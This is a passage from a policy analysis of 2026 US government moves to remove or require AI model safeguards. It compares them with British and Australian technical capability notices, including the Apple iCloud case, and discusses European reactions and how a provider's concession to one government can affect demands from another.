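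Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and design a process for developers to submit unreleased models voluntarily. The government could have access for up to 30 days before release. The order says it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

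According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly completed the review framework in early August and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only", and an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, largely agreed. A developer may legally decline the review, but since June developers have known that the government can abruptly force a released model off the market.

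### Do the two powers rest on the same ground?

A government can believe, without contradicting itself, that the public needs protection from criminals who would use a model to break into hospitals and that its own forces need a model that does not refuse them. Governments treat explosives in roughly the same way.

The justifications are different, though. The argument for requiring safeguards is that a product may hurt people who never agreed to the risk, which is the usual reason for regulating aircraft or medicines. The argument for removing them is that elected officials control the armed forces. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, because protecting the public from a risky product is no reason to make a company retrain its model for the army, and civilian control of the military is no reason to keep a model from ordinary customers.

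Government efforts to remove safeguards and to require them also depend on different laws. The government can use its power as a buyer, the threat of exclusion and perhaps the Defense Production Act to have safeguards removed. It has used export controls and informal pressure to demand them. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully impose a licensing system without statutory authority. In both cases the executive stretched a law written for another purpose and decided for itself what national security required.

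Anthropic's arguments against government orders to remove safeguards would help other companies resist orders to add them. If training a model is expression and the government therefore may not order a developer to remove a model's principles, a developer whose model has few principles could argue that the government may not order it to add any. Courts could avoid this result by considering what a safeguard does, as they have with computer code. That approach would allow many safety requirements, such as a rule against helping users make nerve gas, and the government could still argue for removing a narrow refusal that obstructs military work.

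A later administration could use these powers against different companies. If it distrusted xAI, it could say that Grok's training makes it decline or distort some tasks, and exclude it under the same reading of Section 4713 that now applies to Claude. Another administration that wanted stricter safeguards could hold back models until their developers added them, including safeguards that suited its politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory choke point designed with good intentions will "inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since agencies approve drugs and aircraft every year without much favouritism, but those agencies work from statutes, published standards and records that a court can review.

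The greater danger to suppliers is that an official who can delay a company's most valuable release could quietly ask it to accept "all lawful uses" in a defence contract at the same time. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The company would have little reason to report it, and because the August framework is secret, outsiders could not tell whether the delay followed its rules.

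## Effects on other countries

American AI companies have customers worldwide, so what the US government does to one of them may affect other countries. Foreign governments might copy the powers that the Pentagon used or threatened to use. Foreign customers might lose trust in a supplier whose own government can cut it off or change its product. A company that gives way to one government might also find it harder to refuse the next. Most claims about these effects are predictions, because the dispute is less than a year old and the Pentagon never carried out its threat to compel access. The record on encryption is longer, because Britain and Australia took powers over technology companies years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

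### The British and Australian powers

Britain's power comes from Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (*Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*). Australia passed its law in 2018, and the current version is in the *Telecommunications Act 1997* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025). The strongest order under each law is called a "technical capability notice".

| | Britain | Australia |
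|---|---|---|
| Who may order | The home secretary | The attorney-general, if the security agency ASIO, the police or an anti-corruption body asks and the communications minister approves |
| Who may receive an order | Postal and telecommunications operators, including those abroad | Almost any company whose online service or software has users in Australia |
| What it may require | Keeping the ability to help with warrants and data requests, which can include removing encryption the company applied | Help from a statutory list, such as modifying a service or removing protection that the company can already remove |
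| Who reviews it beforehand | A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge | A technical expert and a retired judge, but only if the company asks for an assessment |
| Main limits | The order must be necessary and proportionate | The order must be reasonable, proportionate and feasible, and must not create a "systemic weakness" |

If a British commissioner refuses to approve a notice, the home secretary can ask the chief commissioner to decide, according to the copy of the Act held by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. In Australia, the company normally gets at least 28 days to comment on a proposed notice, though the attorney-general can shorten this in an emergency. The Defense Production Act gives an American company neither a commissioner's review nor a comment period before it receives an order.

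### Britain's order to Apple

Apple offers an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection for iCloud, its online storage service. Once a user turns it on, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of the stored data, including backups and photos. Apple can't read that data, even if the police have a warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to press reports, the notice required Apple to keep users' data available in decrypted form so that intelligence agencies could obtain it. Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption setting for iCloud, in Britain. Martin (2026) suggests in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the withdrawal effectively complied with the notice, but Computer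 Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* says that Apple withdrew the setting rather than comply. If the notice covered users abroad, as American officials believed, withdrawing the setting only in Britain would not have satisfied it.

Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The home secretary wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, brought their own claim with two individuals.

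The Trump administration took Apple's side. Trump compared the British demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then his director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". A month later Gabbard announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate" for a back door into Americans' encrypted data.

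The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued Apple a new order in September, and quoted two senior British figures who said the US government was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. The new order reportedly covered only users in Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

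On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, although newspapers had been citing official sources for almost two years. The government said it had investigated the leaks and found no government source, but gave no details. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), published by the anoni.net community, the judges inferred that ministers had authorised the briefings. The judges concluded that official confirmation would tell criminals and hostile states very little.

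British judges usually defer heavily on such questions. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that in 2025 the tribunal said it was "bound to accept" the home secretary's view of national security unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. The tribunal still checked her claim against the evidence, much as Judge Lin did with Hegseth's. But its ruling was only about secrecy, and the tribunal accepted that publishing the notice's contents would be harmful.

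The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government could avoid a ruling by withdrawing the notice or settling. Apple disputes that the Act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and argues that the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. As of 21 November, new users in Britain could not turn the setting on, and Apple had not set a deadline for existing users, who will have to turn it off to keep their accounts.

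After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Michael had made nearly the same argument about Anthropic. The argument is somewhat stronger in the British case, because Parliament passed a statute for this kind of order and a judge has to approve each one.

### Australia's "systemic weakness" rule

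The Australian law also gives agencies weaker tools than the technical capability notice. They can ask for voluntary help, or use a technical assistance notice to compel help that a company can already give. They have used their compulsory powers sparingly. The federal police issued their first two assistance notices in 2023–24, five years after the law passed, and before that only the New South Wales police had issued any, according to InnovationAus' *AFP uses encryption powers to order technical assistance*.

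No request or notice may make a company build a systemic weakness into "a form of electronic protection", which includes encryption and password checks. The law defines a systemic weakness as one that "affects a whole class of technology". A weakness doesn't count as systemic if the company introduces it only into devices or services connected with a particular person. Even then, the company can't do anything that creates a material risk of exposing somebody else's secure information to an unauthorised third party. The law also rules out building a new way to decrypt protected data, and any part of a notice that breaks the rule has no effect.

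Australian police who want the messages on a suspect's phone might lawfully require the phone's maker to send it a special software update, as long as the update puts nobody else's data at risk. They couldn't require the maker to weaken the encryption on every phone, so Britain's reported demand that Apple keep a whole country's backups readable would probably be void in Australia.

The rule is hard to apply in borderline cases, because software written for one phone may work on millions of others. A company concerned about this can ask for an independent assessment. The assessors must give the most weight to whether the notice would create a systemic weakness, but the attorney-general makes the final decision.

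### Could these laws reach an AI model's safeguards?

A British technical capability notice is poorly suited to overriding an AI provider's usage restrictions. A chatbot company might count as a telecommunications operator, because the Investigatory Powers Act's definition includes services that help people create or store communications. But a notice is meant to make warrants and data requests workable. For example, it could require the company to keep users' conversations readable for the police. A model's refusal to choose a bombing target doesn't block access to anyone's conversations, and armies don't choose targets under surveillance warrants.

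The same Act provides for national security notices, which come closer to letting the government override an AI provider's restrictions. With a judicial commissioner's approval, the home secretary can make a telecommunications operator in Britain provide services that help an intelligence agency do its work more effectively. Under the Act, whatever a notice requires is "lawful for all purposes". A government could argue that a model with fewer refusals is one of these services. This power wouldn't help the armed forces, though, and the home secretary can't use it mainly to avoid getting a warrant.

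Australia's law clearly covers AI providers, because it applies to anyone who offers an online service with even one user in the country. The kinds of help it lists include modifying a service and helping to develop a technology. ASIO could ask the attorney-general to order a provider to retrain a model that refused to profile suspected terrorists, and the law's text might allow that order.

The systemic weakness rule would probably not protect the provider. A court could decide that a trained refusal is not "electronic protection" because it limits what a model will do for its user, whereas encryption and passwords keep information from people who shouldn't see it. The law might then forbid an order that weakens everyone's encryption but allow one that weakens a model's refusals for everyone, as long as it was reasonable and proportionate.

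The Australian power is also limited to serious crime and national security, and the armed forces can't use it. Australia's foreign intelligence and electronic spying agencies can only ask for voluntary help. Another part of the same act deals with defence needs, but it covers communications links, not software. So neither country's law gives a defence minister the power Hegseth threatened to use.

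### Have other governments copied Washington?

Britain and Australia passed their laws long before the dispute with Anthropic, so they can't have copied the Pentagon. Australia may well have copied Britain, since it used the same name for its notices two years later, but it added a limit that Britain's law lacks. A government that borrows a power may therefore also add limits to it.

There is no public sign that any government has cited Anthropic's treatment as a model for its own law. Other governments would have little to copy yet, because American courts have not settled how far either power reaches. They could also think of threatening a supplier on their own, so if similar threats appeared elsewhere, it would be hard to show that the American case had inspired them.

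European Union law wouldn't stop a member state from demanding "all lawful uses" in its own defence contracts. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely. European officials who dislike the Pentagon's methods would have to limit military AI through the contracts or national laws.

### What American allies said

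Europe reacted much more to the June withdrawal order, which cut off customers everywhere, than to the Pentagon's designation, which concerned American defence contracts. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the reaction as a "wake-up call". Two days later, Euronews' *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* (2026) asked whether Europe could build its own technology.

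That week the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in Evian, and Paris hosted the VivaTech trade fair. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "sovereignty", the ability to use AI without needing a foreign government's permission, was a leading theme at both.

Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Austria evidently still wanted Anthropic's models, so it distrusted the US government more than it distrusted the company. But running Claude in European data centres might not secure Europe's access, because American export rules could still bind Anthropic.

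Concern continued after the order ended. In September, the Polish business daily Puls Biznesu wrote that the interruption was short and caused no losses, but exposed how much German companies depend on Washington (pb.pl's *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec. USA mogą sparaliżować ich gospodarkę jednym kliknięciem* (2026)). The following month, Reiners (2026) argued in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the shutoff had increased Europe's desire for its own AI.

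### Did anyone change what they bought?

Evidence that purchases have changed is very limited. Sputnik's *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026) reports that executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said at VivaTech that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Siemens listed the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron among those it used. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing Europe and the United States drifting apart.

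Even if the report is accurate, the executives were describing arrangements they already had. A large manufacturer doesn't choose, test and install several AI models in the few days between the June order and a trade fair. Their comments show that big European companies saw the risk of relying on one supplier before the order, but not that Anthropic or any other American company lost a contract because of it.

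An alarmed buyer can still have good reasons to keep using American models. If they do its work better, it would lose that benefit every day after switching, while the June interruption lasted only 19 days. Paying for a second model as a backup would be cheaper than switching. A defence ministry might reasonably choose differently, because 19 days without a model it relied on could be disastrous in a war. It might want a model it can run on its own computers, whoever made it.

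Better evidence would be a government tender that newly excludes American models, or a buyer that moved a contract and publicly linked the move to the June order. Large organisations buy slowly, so neither would necessarily have appeared by December, and it is too early to conclude that the dispute did no commercial harm abroad.

### Two governments ask for the same model

In 2025, Britain wanted Apple to provide access to encrypted data, while the United States wanted Americans' data left alone. Britain's notice to Apple was secret, so Apple needed British permission to discuss it in Washington. Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

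AI companies could face a harder conflict. Suppose a provider has trained its model to refuse to build profiles of people from their phone records. Country A has free elections and independent courts, and its parliament allows such profiling of terrorism suspects if a judge approves. Its government asks for a version of the model without the refusal, and the provider makes one. Country B, whose security service needs no warrant and regularly jails journalists, then asks for the same version.

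Once the provider has helped A, it can no longer truthfully tell B that no such version exists, that making one would take months, or that it refuses everyone. It can still say that B has no independent courts, but B will reply that profiling journalists is legal under its own law. If the provider's only rule is that customers may do whatever their law allows, the provider has no principled answer. Allowing "all lawful uses" gives people much less protection in a country where the government can make anything lawful.

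The usual reply is that states already demand what they can enforce. If B can close its market to the provider or arrest the provider's local staff, it will ask for the same version whether or not A asked first. On this view, refusing A would have deprived A of a useful tool without protecting anyone in B.

Some invented numbers make these views easier to compare. Suppose the provider loses 8 points by helping B if it has to make the new version from scratch (5 for the work and 3 for damage to its reputation). If the version already exists, it loses only 3 points (1 for delivery and 2 for reputation). The provider helps if it would lose more from B's punishment for refusing.

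| B's punishment for refusing | If the provider never helped A | If the provider already helped A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Refuses | Refuses |
| 6 points | Refuses | Helps |
| 12 points | Helps | Helps |

The first concession changes the outcome only when the provider would lose between 3 and 8 points from B's punishment. The reply is right that a very powerful government gets its way and a weak one fails with or without the precedent, but governments in between benefit from it. The effect would be smaller if the provider's customers objected much more to its helping B than to its helping A, because its reputation would then suffer nearly as much as before.

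The Apple case partly supports each side. Britain made its demand without waiting for another government to win the same concession. But its spokesperson defended the notice by pointing to Apple's past cooperation, saying the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help. Apple has always held the keys to ordinary iCloud backups, and the government used that fact to present a new obligation as a continuation of existing practice.

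American behaviour is evidence against the strongest claims about precedent. The FBI tried to make Apple defeat an iPhone's protections in 2016, yet in 2025 American officials objected to Britain's demand and apparently got it narrowed. Governments seem to object when a demand affects their own citizens, even if they have made similar demands themselves. The American objections helped Apple, but a provider that had just fought its own government might not get the same support.

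Companies can sometimes keep a concession within one country. Apple withdrew its Advanced Data Protection setting for iCloud in Britain but kept offering it elsewhere, and in mainland China a local company runs iCloud and stores the data there. An American AI provider could also tell another country that the US government forbids the sale. That would often be true for a rival state, but less often for a friendly one with a poor human rights record.

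B's ability to demand the same help also depends on what the provider conceded to A. If the provider only dropped a contract term for A, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do, B has no new version to ask for, and the provider can offer B a stricter contract. If the provider retrained a model for A, B can demand it more easily because the work is already done. The provider could refuse B more easily if, before helping A, it had published conditions that B couldn't meet, such as requiring a judge to approve each use. If A has the model's weights, B might get the model even if the provider refuses, because A could share the weights or B's spies could steal them.
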